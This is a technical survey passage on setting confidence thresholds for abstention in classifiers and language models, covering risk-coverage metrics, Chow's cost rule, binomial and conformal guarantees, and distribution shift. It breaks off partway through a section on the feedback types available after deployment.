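# Learning confidence thresholds for abstention from feedback on correct answers

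## What a confidence threshold does and what it should aim for

Selective prediction, also called classification with a reject option, lets a prediction system decline some of the questions it receives. The idea dates to the 1950s, when machines for reading printed characters could set aside a doubtful character instead of guessing. Similarly, a medical classifier can pass an unclear scan to a doctor, a telephone system can hand a caller to an operator, and a language model can reply "I don't know". Such a system usually decides whether to answer by comparing its confidence score for the answer with a single threshold. It gives the answer if the score is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise.

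An operator with a large set of questions whose correct answers are known can choose the threshold using fairly standard statistics. Many operators have no such set, or have one that no longer resembles the questions coming in, so they have to learn the threshold from whatever feedback the system's answers produce. An abstention doesn't reveal whether the withheld answer would have been right, wrong answers may go unreported, and in the extreme case only correct answers produce any feedback. Whether a threshold learned this way is good depends on what it is meant to achieve, which the operator has to decide.

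### Coverage and selective risk

A confidence score is any number that is higher when the system rates its answer more likely to be correct. It might be the probability that a classifier assigns to its top label, or the output of a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. Two quantities describe what a threshold on that score does: coverage, the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

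El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, put this in a general form. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f produces an answer to input x and g(x) is the probability of giving that answer. Coverage is the average value of g. Selective risk is the average of loss times g, divided by coverage. A threshold t is the special case where g(x) is 1 if the score is at least t and 0 otherwise. The loss here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that other losses are preferable where accuracy is misleading, for instance when one class is much rarer than the others.

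As a running example, suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer with score c is correct with probability c. A system that answers everything is right half the time. With a threshold of t, it answers only the questions with scores between t and 1, so coverage is 1 − t. The error probabilities of those answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 − t, so their average, the selective risk, is (1 − t)/2. A threshold of 0.8 gives 20% coverage and 10% risk. Lowering it to 0.5 raises coverage to 50% and risk to 25%.

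The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every setting of the threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) computes it from real data by sorting n labelled answers from most to least confident and, for each i, plotting the error rate among the top i answers against a coverage of i/n. In the running example, risk is always half of coverage, so the curve is a straight line from zero risk at zero coverage to 50% risk at full coverage.

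Real curves are less tidy, but their two ends always mean the same thing. At full coverage the system is an ordinary classifier. At the other end it must never be wrong, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this requirement for noise-free problems, in which the family being searched contains a perfect classifier. For linear classifiers, they found a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero risk must reject everything. They concluded that, in practice, very small risk targets may require giving up nearly all the coverage. The same happens in the running example, for the simpler reason that only a score of exactly 1 guarantees a correct answer.

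### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways, and a threshold relies on them differently.

Ranking is the ability to put correct answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC of failures (the area under the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score with no information, 1 for a perfect score, and 5/6 in the running example. Ranking determines the risk-coverage curve. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better risk-coverage curve throughout exactly when it has the better ROC curve throughout.

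Scores are calibrated if 80% of the answers that receive a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. The scores in the running example are calibrated by construction. If the system reported the square of each score instead, the order of the answers and the curve would stay the same. But a threshold of 0.8 would admit only answers whose original score was at least 0.894, and coverage would drop from 20% to about 10.6%. The operator could fix this completely by lowering the threshold to 0.64.

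Calibration without ranking is worse. Half of all answers in the running example are correct, so a system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would be calibrated, but any threshold would make it either answer every question or abstain on all of them.

Something close to this happens with language models. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on rationales from a stronger teacher model, chose to solve 82.4% of the questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question. A version trained by reinforcement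 learning on the same kind of label made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

According to Franc and colleagues, a threshold needs a proper uncertainty score, meaning one that puts inputs in the same order as their true error probabilities. Any such score supports the best possible abstention rule if the operator adjusts the threshold to suit it. Calibration matters when the operator wants to calculate the threshold instead of finding it by trial on labelled data.

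Miscalibration that varies from one kind of question to another also damages the ranking, so the separation is not complete. Suppose a score overstates the chance of being correct by 0.1 for one class of input and understates it by 0.1 for another. At a score of 0.8, the true chances are 0.7 and 0.9, so a single threshold will accept weaker answers from the first class while refusing stronger ones from the second. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that a single cutoff on estimated probabilities is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

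Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Boosting with Abstention*, train a separate rejection function alongside the classifier instead of thresholding the classifier's own confidence. They describe a case with linear classifiers in which the inputs worth refusing all lie to one side, including points far from the decision boundary. The classifier's confidence is high at those points, so no threshold on it can select the right region.

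### What the area under the curve measures

To compare confidence scores with a single number per method, researchers usually use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels from 0 to 1. A lower AURC is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected risk if someone picked the coverage target uniformly at random.

In the running example, the area is 0.25. Ordering the same answers at random would give a flat curve at 50% risk and an area of 0.5. *When should we trust the annotation* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses a random baseline of this kind. If all the correct answers came before all the wrong ones, the area would be about 0.153. Some researchers subtract this ideal value to try to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy and measure only ranking. According to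 *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), the result still depends on accuracy.

The most obvious problem with using the area under a curve is that it averages over thresholds nobody would use. In the running example, three quarters of the area comes from coverage above 50%, where the threshold is below 0.5 and the system gives answers that are more likely wrong than right. Two methods can also have equal areas even though one is better at low coverage and the other at high coverage. An operator who plans to run at 20% coverage therefore learns very little from the area.

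AURC also gives heavy weight to a few confident mistakes. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites the measure as a weighted error rate in which each wrong answer has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of answers with lower scores. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has weight 0.69, compared with 4.6 at the boundary of the top 1% and 6.9 at the boundary of the top 0.1%. The logarithm arises because a mistake near the top is counted at almost every coverage level, including the low ones, where it makes up a larger share of the answers.

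Traub and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. Of the two methods they compared, one had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the other had the lower (better) AURC. Four of the first method's 446 mistakes, all within the most confident 27% of its answers, raised its AURC the most. The images behind these mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so noise in the benchmark may have determined the result.

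Their remedy is to average a different quantity, the number of wrong answers given as a share of *all* questions, including those the system declined. Each mistake then has weight G, which never exceeds 1. For 0/1 loss the resulting area, AUGRC, has a closed form, where A is the AUROC of failures and a is the accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − A) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the running example, A = 5/6 and a = 1/2, so the AUGRC is 1/6. Better ranking or better accuracy always lowers AUGRC, but does not always lower AURC. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

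AUGRC is meant for comparing methods, though, and Traub and colleagues keep selective risk for describing a system at its chosen threshold. That seems right, because a patient who has received a diagnosis wants to know how often diagnoses of that sort are wrong, and the cases the system declined don't affect that rate. Neither area indicates where to put the threshold. The coverage a score allows at a stated level of risk is more useful for that, and *When should we trust the annotation* reports it next to the area.

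### Chow's cost rule

The oldest principle for setting the threshold comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. The best system then has the lowest expected loss.

The rule follows in two lines. Give the system +1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

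p − λ(1 − p)

and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile when the expression is at least zero, which happens when p ≥ λ/(1 + λ). If a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one gains, the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 4 it is 0.8, with λ = 9 it is 0.9, and with λ = 19 it is 0.95. (The same points can serve as a reward in training, which "Training language models to abstain" takes up.)

Much of the literature writes the rule in terms of losses: 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and d for abstaining. The system should abstain when the probability of error exceeds d. The two versions agree when d = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 4 corresponds to an abstention cost of 0.2. Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, interprets this cost as the largest error probability the operator will tolerate on a single question. Cortes and colleagues note that with only two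 possible labels, abstention makes sense only if the cost is below one half, since a coin toss is wrong only half the time. This limit does not apply to questions with many possible answers.

We can check the rule on the running example. With λ = 4 and a threshold of t, the average score per question is 2.5(1 − t²) − 4(1 − t) points. If the system answers every question, it loses an average of 1.5 points per question. The average score is highest at t = 0.8, where it is 0.1, and falls to 0.075 at t = 0.9. The maximum is small because the system abstains on four out of five questions and scores zero on those.

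Under Chow's rule, whether to answer a question depends only on λ and the probability that the answer is correct, not on the other questions. But the rule needs a calibrated score. If answers scored 0.8 are correct only 60% of the time, a threshold of 0.8 admits answers that lose one point each on average.

### Average error and marginal error

An operator might prefer to skip the points and require that no more than 10% of the answers given be wrong. In the running example, this limit leads to a threshold of 0.8, the same as λ = 4 does. The two policies don't always coincide, because the 10% limits the error rate across all answers given, while 0.8 is the minimum confidence required for each answer.

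An answer with a score of 0.8 has a 20% chance of being wrong. This is the marginal error, the error rate of answers scored at the threshold. The 10% is the average error over all answers scored from 0.8 to 1, most of which are more likely to be correct than those at the threshold. Chow's rule sets the marginal error, while a risk target sets the average. The figures for the running example are as follows.

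| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk (average error) | Marginal error | Penalty λ at which Chow's rule gives this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 19 |

The marginal error is exactly double the average here because the scores are uniform, and other distributions give other ratios. But whenever the score ranks answers correctly, the marginal error is at least as high as the average, because the answers at the threshold are the least reliable ones the system gives.

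Confusing the two can lower the score considerably. Suppose an operator with λ = 4 correctly works out that each answer should have at most a 20% chance of error, but then tunes the threshold until 20% of all answers given are wrong. The threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and coverage doubles, but the score drops to zero, the same as abstaining on every question. Answers above 0.8 still earn 0.1 points per question, but answers between 0.6 and 0.8 lose 0.1.

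Franc and colleagues prove the general result for an operator who wants as much coverage as possible without letting selective risk exceed a target r. The best policy is again a cutoff on each answer's error probability, set at r + b, where b is never negative. The cutoff can exceed r because very safe answers lower the average error rate, which lets the system include some riskier ones. In the running example with r = 10%, answers scoring above 0.9 have error rates below 10% and produce 0.005 fewer errors per question than they would at exactly 10%. Answers scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 have error rates above 10% and produce 0.005 more. Including both groups brings selective risk to exactly 10%, so the cutoff is an error probability of 20% and b is 10 percentage points.

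### Which target suits which system

A third target, besides cost and risk, fixes coverage and minimizes risk at that coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three targets lead to the same form of rule, a cutoff on the error probability. When many answers are tied at the cutoff, the system may have to choose at random which of them to give. Any threshold is therefore the right one for some cost, some risk limit and some coverage level. In the running example, a threshold of 0.8 is right for a penalty of 4, a risk limit of 10% and a coverage requirement of 20%.

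The targets are no longer equivalent when the questions change. Suppose the questions become harder, so that low scores are common, high scores are rare, and the density of scores changes from uniform to 2(1 − c). The scores are still calibrated, but only a third of all answers, including those withheld, are correct. An operator who keeps to the original target has to do the following:

| Target | New threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Marginal error |
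|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ = 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 13.3% | 20% |
| Selective risk at most 10% | 0.85 | 2.25% | 10% | 15% |
| Coverage at least 20% | 0.55 | 20% | 30% | 45% |

Under the cost target, the threshold stays where it was and the average error rises. The risk target raises the threshold. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.85 implies a penalty of about 5.7, so the operator now acts as if mistakes had become worse, although they haven't changed. The coverage target lowers the threshold until nearly half of the borderline answers are wrong.

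A cost target suits systems where the costs of an error and an abstention are both known and each question can be treated separately. Cortes and colleagues give the example of call routing, where passing a caller to a human operator has a fixed cost. Often there is no such figure. Balsubramani observes that there may be no clear way to choose the cost of abstention, and Franc and colleagues mention applications in which errors and abstentions have costs in different physical units. A hospital, for example, would have to state how many minutes of a radiologist's time a missed tumour is worth, which most hospitals would be reluctant to do.

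For such cases, El-Yaniv and Wiener discuss the alternatives that Pietraszek introduced in 2005. A risk target fits medical and quality-assurance work, where the aim is to reduce errors to a level the user specifies. A coverage target fits a system that sends rejected cases to a human expert who can handle only a limited number. El-Yaniv and Wiener don't say which is best, because the right model depends on the application. They recommend mapping the full trade-off between risk and coverage, so that any of these targets can be read off it.

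A risk target constrains only an average, so good results on easy questions can offset bad results on hard ones, which different people may be asking. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions with a single threshold chosen to limit overall risk. Under a moderate shift in the mix of question groups, the error rate within a group exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group removed the violations for two of the three models on one benchmark, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. A cost target largely avoids this problem when the score is well calibrated, because it limits the error probability of every answer. That protection is lost if the score is calibrated only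 on average and is overconfident for some group.

A cost target can also provide a risk guarantee. Chow showed in 1970, as El-Yaniv and Wiener recount, that when all the probabilities are known, the abstention cost d is an upper bound on the probability of error. An operator who wants at most 10% of answers wrong can therefore set d = 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.9. The bound is loose. In the running example, only 5% of the answers would be wrong, and the system would give half as many answers as a 10% risk limit permits. But the 10% limit would apply to each answer's probability of error as well as to the average, and it would still hold if the questions became harder, as long as the scores stayed calibrated.

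The evidence needed to check a threshold depends on whether the target is selective risk or marginal error. The error rate among all the answers given is an estimate of selective risk, so every checked answer contributes to it ("Setting the threshold from a fully labelled sample" covers how many are needed for a guarantee). Marginal error can be estimated only from answers near the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8 in the running example, answers scoring between 0.8 and 0.85 make up a quarter of those given and one in twenty of all questions. An operator with a λ of 4 who sees that 10% of answers are wrong may decide that the threshold is too strict and lower it, even though it is already correct.

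## Setting the threshold from a fully labelled sample

An operator who labels a sample of questions can check all of the system's answers, including those it would have withheld. The operator can then find the error rate at any threshold by counting. This rate varies between samples, so a threshold with a 7% error rate on one sample might have an 11% error rate on the next.

The usual procedure has five steps:

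1. Set aside labelled questions that played no part in training the system or its confidence score.
2. Run the system on all of them, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is correct.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that score at or above it and the errors among them.
4. Turn each count into an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with it.
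5. Take the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target.

Sometimes no threshold passes. The operator then has to label more questions, relax the target or let the system abstain on everything.

### An exact bound on the error rate

Suppose the operator in the running example labels 3,600 questions and wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong. At a threshold of 0.86, the system gives 500 answers and 35 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 7%, but the true rate may be higher.

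If the true rate were b, the number of errors in 500 answers would follow a binomial distribution. The bound is the value of b at which 35 errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (j = 0 to 35) C(500, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(500 − j) = 0.05

The solution is b ≈ 9.2%. At any higher rate, a sample this good would occur less than 5% of the time, so the operator can accept the threshold with 95% confidence. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is valid at every sample size. A simpler bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln 20 / 1000), or 5.5 percentage points, to the observed rate. That bound is 12.5%, so the operator would have to reject the same threshold.

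The next table gives counts typical of the running example. Its last column allows for there being six candidates, for reasons explained below.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Bound allowing for six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 360 | 18 | 5.0% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.88 | 430 | 26 | 6.0% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.86 | 500 | 35 | 7.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
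| 0.84 | 575 | 46 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.82 | 650 | 59 | 9.1% | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 0.80 | 720 | 72 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% |

The lowest threshold that passes under the 95% bound is 0.86, which gives 14% coverage. The true best threshold is 0.8, with 20% coverage, so uncertainty makes the system withhold nearly a third of the answers it could have given. Coverage would reach about 19% with 36,000 labels, but with 360, no threshold would pass in most samples.

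Certifying a threshold also requires a minimum number of labelled answers above it. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, point out that even if all of those answers are correct, there must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) of them, where α is the target error rate and δ is the permitted chance of a false certificate. At 95% confidence, that means 29 answers for a 10% target, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Only answers above the threshold count, so a system with 10% coverage needs about ten times as many labelled questions.

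### Why the best-looking threshold disappoints

The 95% confidence applies to a threshold that the operator fixed before seeing the results. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results will tend to pick one whose results on the sample were inflated by chance.

The effect is strongest when there is no confidence bound. In the running example, a threshold of 0.78 has a true risk of 11%, but the observed risk would be 10% or less in about one in five samples of this size. An operator who takes the lowest threshold with an observed risk under 10% will choose 0.78 or lower in many of those samples. A confidence bound makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't remove their cause. If ten thresholds were all slightly too low and the operator tested each on separate data, at least one would pass a 95% bound up to 40% of the time. Thresholds tested on the same sample share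 most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

Messoudi and Mansar measured the effect on a closely related task. Their models either allow or block messages, or discard or keep documents. The error rate is the share of allowed messages that should have been blocked, or of discarded documents that should have been kept. They tested 47 combinations of model and dataset, set six error limits for each, and chose thresholds on samples of 250 to 1,051 labelled items. When they chose the most useful threshold whose error rate on the sample was within the limit, the error rate on test items exceeded the limit in 108 of 209 settings. With Learn then Test, a method that corrects for the selection, it exceeded the limit in 12 of 153.

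The difference is real but smaller than it looks from the counts. A threshold exactly at the limit will exceed it by chance on about half of all test sets, and the average excess was only 1.2 percentage points. The corrected method also certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, mostly those with strict limits, so the remaining 153 were easier.

### Correcting for the search

Testing fewer thresholds reduces the problem. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) sorts the labelled answers by score and runs a binary search. If the bound at the current threshold is within the target, the search moves to a lower threshold, and otherwise to a higher one. With m labels this takes about log₂ m steps, and each step gets an equal share of δ. For 3,600 labels there are 12 steps, so each bound must hold with 99.6% confidence instead of 95%. The bound at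 threshold 0.86 then rises to 10.6% and fails, while the bound at 0.88 is 9.7% and passes.

Their proof sketch treats each threshold in the search as fixed in advance, but the search picks each one using earlier results from the same sample. This does little harm if risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, as it should with a good confidence score.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with δ set to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With the threshold calibrated on about 5,000 images for a 1% error target, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark with a thousand classes, a ResNet-50 network had to abstain on about half of the images to reach a 5% target and on three quarters to reach 2%.

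*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) chooses the threshold by hypothesis testing. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the target, and certifies the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the target. For 35 errors in 500 answers and a 10% target, it is about 1.2%. The method then applies a standard correction for multiple tests, so that the chance of certifying any threshold whose risk exceeds the target is at most δ.

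The crudest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With the six in the table, each test must pass at the 0.83% level, so 0.86 fails and the operator must use 0.88 instead. A finer grid makes every threshold harder to certify. With 100 candidates, the bound at 0.86 would be 11.5%.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The operator chooses an order for the thresholds in advance, normally from strictest to most permissive, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. In the table, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 pass and 0.84 fails, so the operator uses 0.86. The operator does not need to divide δ among the tests, because a bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

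Testing must stop at the first threshold that fails. If 0.84 fails, the operator may not use 0.82, even if 0.82 would pass. Testing starts with the strictest thresholds, which have the fewest answers above them, so it can end early for lack of data. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers above them.

Both methods give a guarantee about the answers given that holds with high probability. If 100 operators each labelled their own sample and used δ = 0.05, about 95 or more would get either a threshold whose selective risk is within the target or no threshold at all. The others would get a threshold that is too low, and they could not tell this from their data.

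### Conformal risk control

An operator who only needs the limit to hold on average can use more of the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for any loss that never increases as the system becomes stricter. Counting one loss for each question that the system answers wrongly meets this condition, because raising the threshold can only remove wrong answers. For n labelled questions, with W(t) wrong answers at threshold t, the operator takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

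(W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer. This correction is very small. Suppose the operator allows wrong answers on at most 2% of all questions, which corresponds to a selective risk of 10% at 20% coverage. With 3,600 labels, the rule permits 71 wrong answers, and the threshold is just above 0.80.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it holds on average over both the labelled sample and the next question. Some samples will give thresholds that are too low and others thresholds that are too high, and these errors can offset one another in the average. The error rate is also a share of questions asked rather than of answers given, so a system that answered only 4% of questions and got half of them wrong would still meet the 2% limit.

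Selective risk doesn't fit the rule because it can increase when the system becomes stricter. For example, if 35 of 500 answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes one correct answer, 35 of the remaining 499 are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can increase in this way, its average can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. A reasonable confidence score will not come near this worst case, but the rule no longer guarantees that the average loss stays within the target.

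Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the condition with a measure of stability. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one labelled question is left out. If the operator takes the lowest threshold that meets the target on the sample, the result limits average selective risk to the target plus

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

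With 3,600 labels, a 10% target and an average K of 10, the addition is half a percentage point. K is small when the score ranks answers well, because the running error rate then crosses the target once and moves away. If the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking, one label can move the threshold a long way.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that the proof of this formula limits an average over all questions, so the addition must be divided by coverage to limit the error rate among answers. This follows from the algebra, and at 20% coverage it turns an addition of half a point into two and a half points. They also note that Angelopoulos's method of estimating K by resampling the data has no general guarantee for finite samples.

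### Calibrating language models

Three methods from 2026 apply these ideas to language models, and their results for coverage are very different.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) use confidence-interval calibration, which is close to the procedure at the start of this section. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. They scored confidence by sampling ten responses to each question and measuring how much their meanings disagreed. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

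They mainly compare the exact binomial bound with Hoeffding's. On TriviaQA with a 10% target error rate, the exact bound raised coverage for every model, by between 3 and 14 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-3B, which is wrong on 16.3% of all questions, coverage rose from 38.1% to 51.7%, with 8.6% of its answers wrong. At a 5% target, Hoeffding's bound gave no threshold for Qwen2.5-7B in any of the 100 splits. The exact bound gave one in 96 of them, with average coverage of 39.0%.

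These results have a weaker guarantee than the paper's theorem provides. The theorem fixes a grid of thresholds in advance and divides δ among them. The algorithm in the experiments tests every observed score at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but the algorithm continues past thresholds that fail and keeps the most permissive one that passes. The error rate can then exceed the target when the model can barely meet it. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the average error rate on the test half of those splits was 5.5%. Even a correct procedure could give such a result, because δ limits the share of *all* samples that yield a bad threshold. If few samples yield any threshold, bad ones may make up a large part of those that do.

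Wang and colleagues aim for an average guarantee on selective risk. They begin with an earlier rule that accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of answers. For a constructed distribution with 25 labelled questions and a 20% target, they calculate that this rule has a selective risk of 20.8%. Their own method first uses a separate labelled sample to certify a safe threshold, the anchor, that leaves some room below the target. It then adds up to h answers from just below the anchor, where

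(1 − α) · h ≤ (n + 1) · η · (1 − q)

Here η is the anchor's coverage times the gap between the target and the anchor's risk, and q bounds the chance that the anchor looks unsafe in the second sample. The idea is that the anchor's risk is far enough below the target that the overall risk would still meet it even if every added answer were wrong.

That assumption is cautious, so the method adds few answers in the running example. An anchor at 0.9 has 10% coverage and 5% risk, so η is 0.005, the largest value available at a 10% target. With 3,600 labels, q is about 0.6 and h is 8. Even if the operator knew η exactly, the method would add at most eight answers to the 360 or so above the anchor.

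On real data the margins were often larger. Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen models on three benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA with a 20% target, the better of their two versions raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points over the anchor. For Qwen2.5-32B, coverage rose from 67.3% to 77.5% and selective risk from 5.4% to 7.8%. On TriviaQA, coverage rose by at most 1.8 points, and two models showed no gain.

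These gains are measured from the method's own low starting point. When Qwen2.5-32B answered almost every CommonsenseQA question, it got only 16% wrong, so a 20% target required hardly any abstention. The researchers had first chosen the anchor with the largest margin, and when they used the most permissive certified anchor instead, coverage rose to nearly 100%. Learn then Test is the better choice for most operators. It had higher coverage than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, even though its guarantee is stricter, applying to the particular threshold it selects and not just to an average over samples.

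In group-conditional control, Salem and colleagues calculate a binomial bound for every group with at least 30 labelled questions and divide δ among the groups so that all the bounds hold at once. If an answer doesn't meet the threshold for its own group, the system can still give it if it meets the threshold for a broader group. The broader threshold has to be strict because it applies only to the harder questions left over.

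With a 10% target for selective risk, this lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 84.9% under a single threshold to 47.8%. About 11 points of the 37-point drop came from dividing δ, and the rest came from how the groups fit together. Selective risk fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the target, so much of the drop in coverage was not needed to meet it.

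The single threshold in that comparison exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although the aim was 5%, even when the test questions came from the same source as the labelled ones. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration samples. But the exact bound is valid for small samples, so a more likely explanation is that they picked the best of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and then measured the result on only about 590 test questions.

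### When future questions differ

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the labelled and future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, or are at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The model, the prompt and the confidence score must also stay the same.

If the questions become harder, the guarantee no longer holds, though the error rate may still meet the target. Under the harder mix of questions from the previous section, where the density of scores is 2(1 − c), a threshold of 0.86 has a selective risk of 9.3%. This meets the 10% target because the operator had to leave a margin for the small sample. With 36,000 labels, the operator would have chosen a threshold of about 0.81, and the same shift would raise its risk to about 12.5%. A larger sample therefore gives more coverage for the same target but leaves less margin if the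 questions change.

Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold failed to meet the target in 47% of trials on a test set with additional hard questions, where "hard" meant that the model itself gave a low confidence score. When they used a different model's score to define difficulty, the target was still exceeded in 31% to 39% of trials, so the failure doesn't depend on defining difficulty by the model's own score.

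Changing the prompt had a worse effect. The researchers calibrated Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt and then switched to one that asked for explicit reasoning. With the old threshold, 20.3% of answers were wrong, twice the target. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Switching to more formal wording made almost no difference. An operator can't easily tell in advance whether a new prompt will have a large effect.

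A shift can also make a system abstain too much. With a threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 28.8% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 69.5% after calibration on ARC-Challenge itself. Two other models answered none. Llama's coverage rose to 55.9% with 100 new labels and 70.4% with 500, but 25 were too few to certify anything. Operators need audits after deployment to know when new labels are necessary ("Checking and repairing a threshold in use"). Some conformal methods instead update the threshold as outcomes arrive ("Recomputing the threshold from accumulated correct answers").

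The procedure also needs every label, including those for answers below the current threshold, because the operator can't otherwise count the errors that a lower threshold would let through. Random mistakes in the labels tend to reduce coverage without raising the error rate. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and its error rate fell too. Most answers are correct, so random flips mark more correct answers as wrong than the reverse.

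Unreported errors have the opposite effect and make the risk look too low. Suppose the operator relies on users to report wrong answers, and they report only half of them. The 35 errors reported in 500 answers would then mean 70 actual errors and a true risk of 14%. The binomial bound would still be 9.2%, and the threshold would pass. Collecting more data at the same reporting rate would only bring the bound closer to 7%.

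## Working out which outcomes the feedback reveals

Feedback from a system in use has gaps other than unreported errors. The missing feedback determines which mistakes in the threshold an operator can detect.

### Four outcomes and five kinds of feedback

Each question has one of four outcomes. The system answers correctly, answers wrongly, withholds a correct answer, or withholds a wrong one. If the system in the running example receives 5,000 questions with its threshold at 0.8, the average count for each outcome is as follows.

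| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | 900 | 100 |
| System abstains | 1,600 | 2,400 |

The operator always knows the coverage, because the system's log gives the total for each row. To calculate the selective risk, the operator must also know how the top row splits between correct and incorrect answers. To decide whether to lower the threshold, the operator must know something about the bottom row, at least for scores just under 0.8.

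| Feedback | Answered, correct | Answered, wrong | Abstained, would be correct | Abstained, would be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A hospital where a radiologist also reads every scan |
| Verdict on every answer | Yes | Yes | No | No | A system that recommends cancer treatments and receives data on how each tumour responds |
| Confirmations only | Some | No | No | No | An advertising system that records clicks |
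| Complaints only | No | Some | No | No | A chatbot with a button for reporting bad answers |
| Labels only after abstention | No | No | Yes | Yes | A smart speaker that sends hard requests to a larger model |

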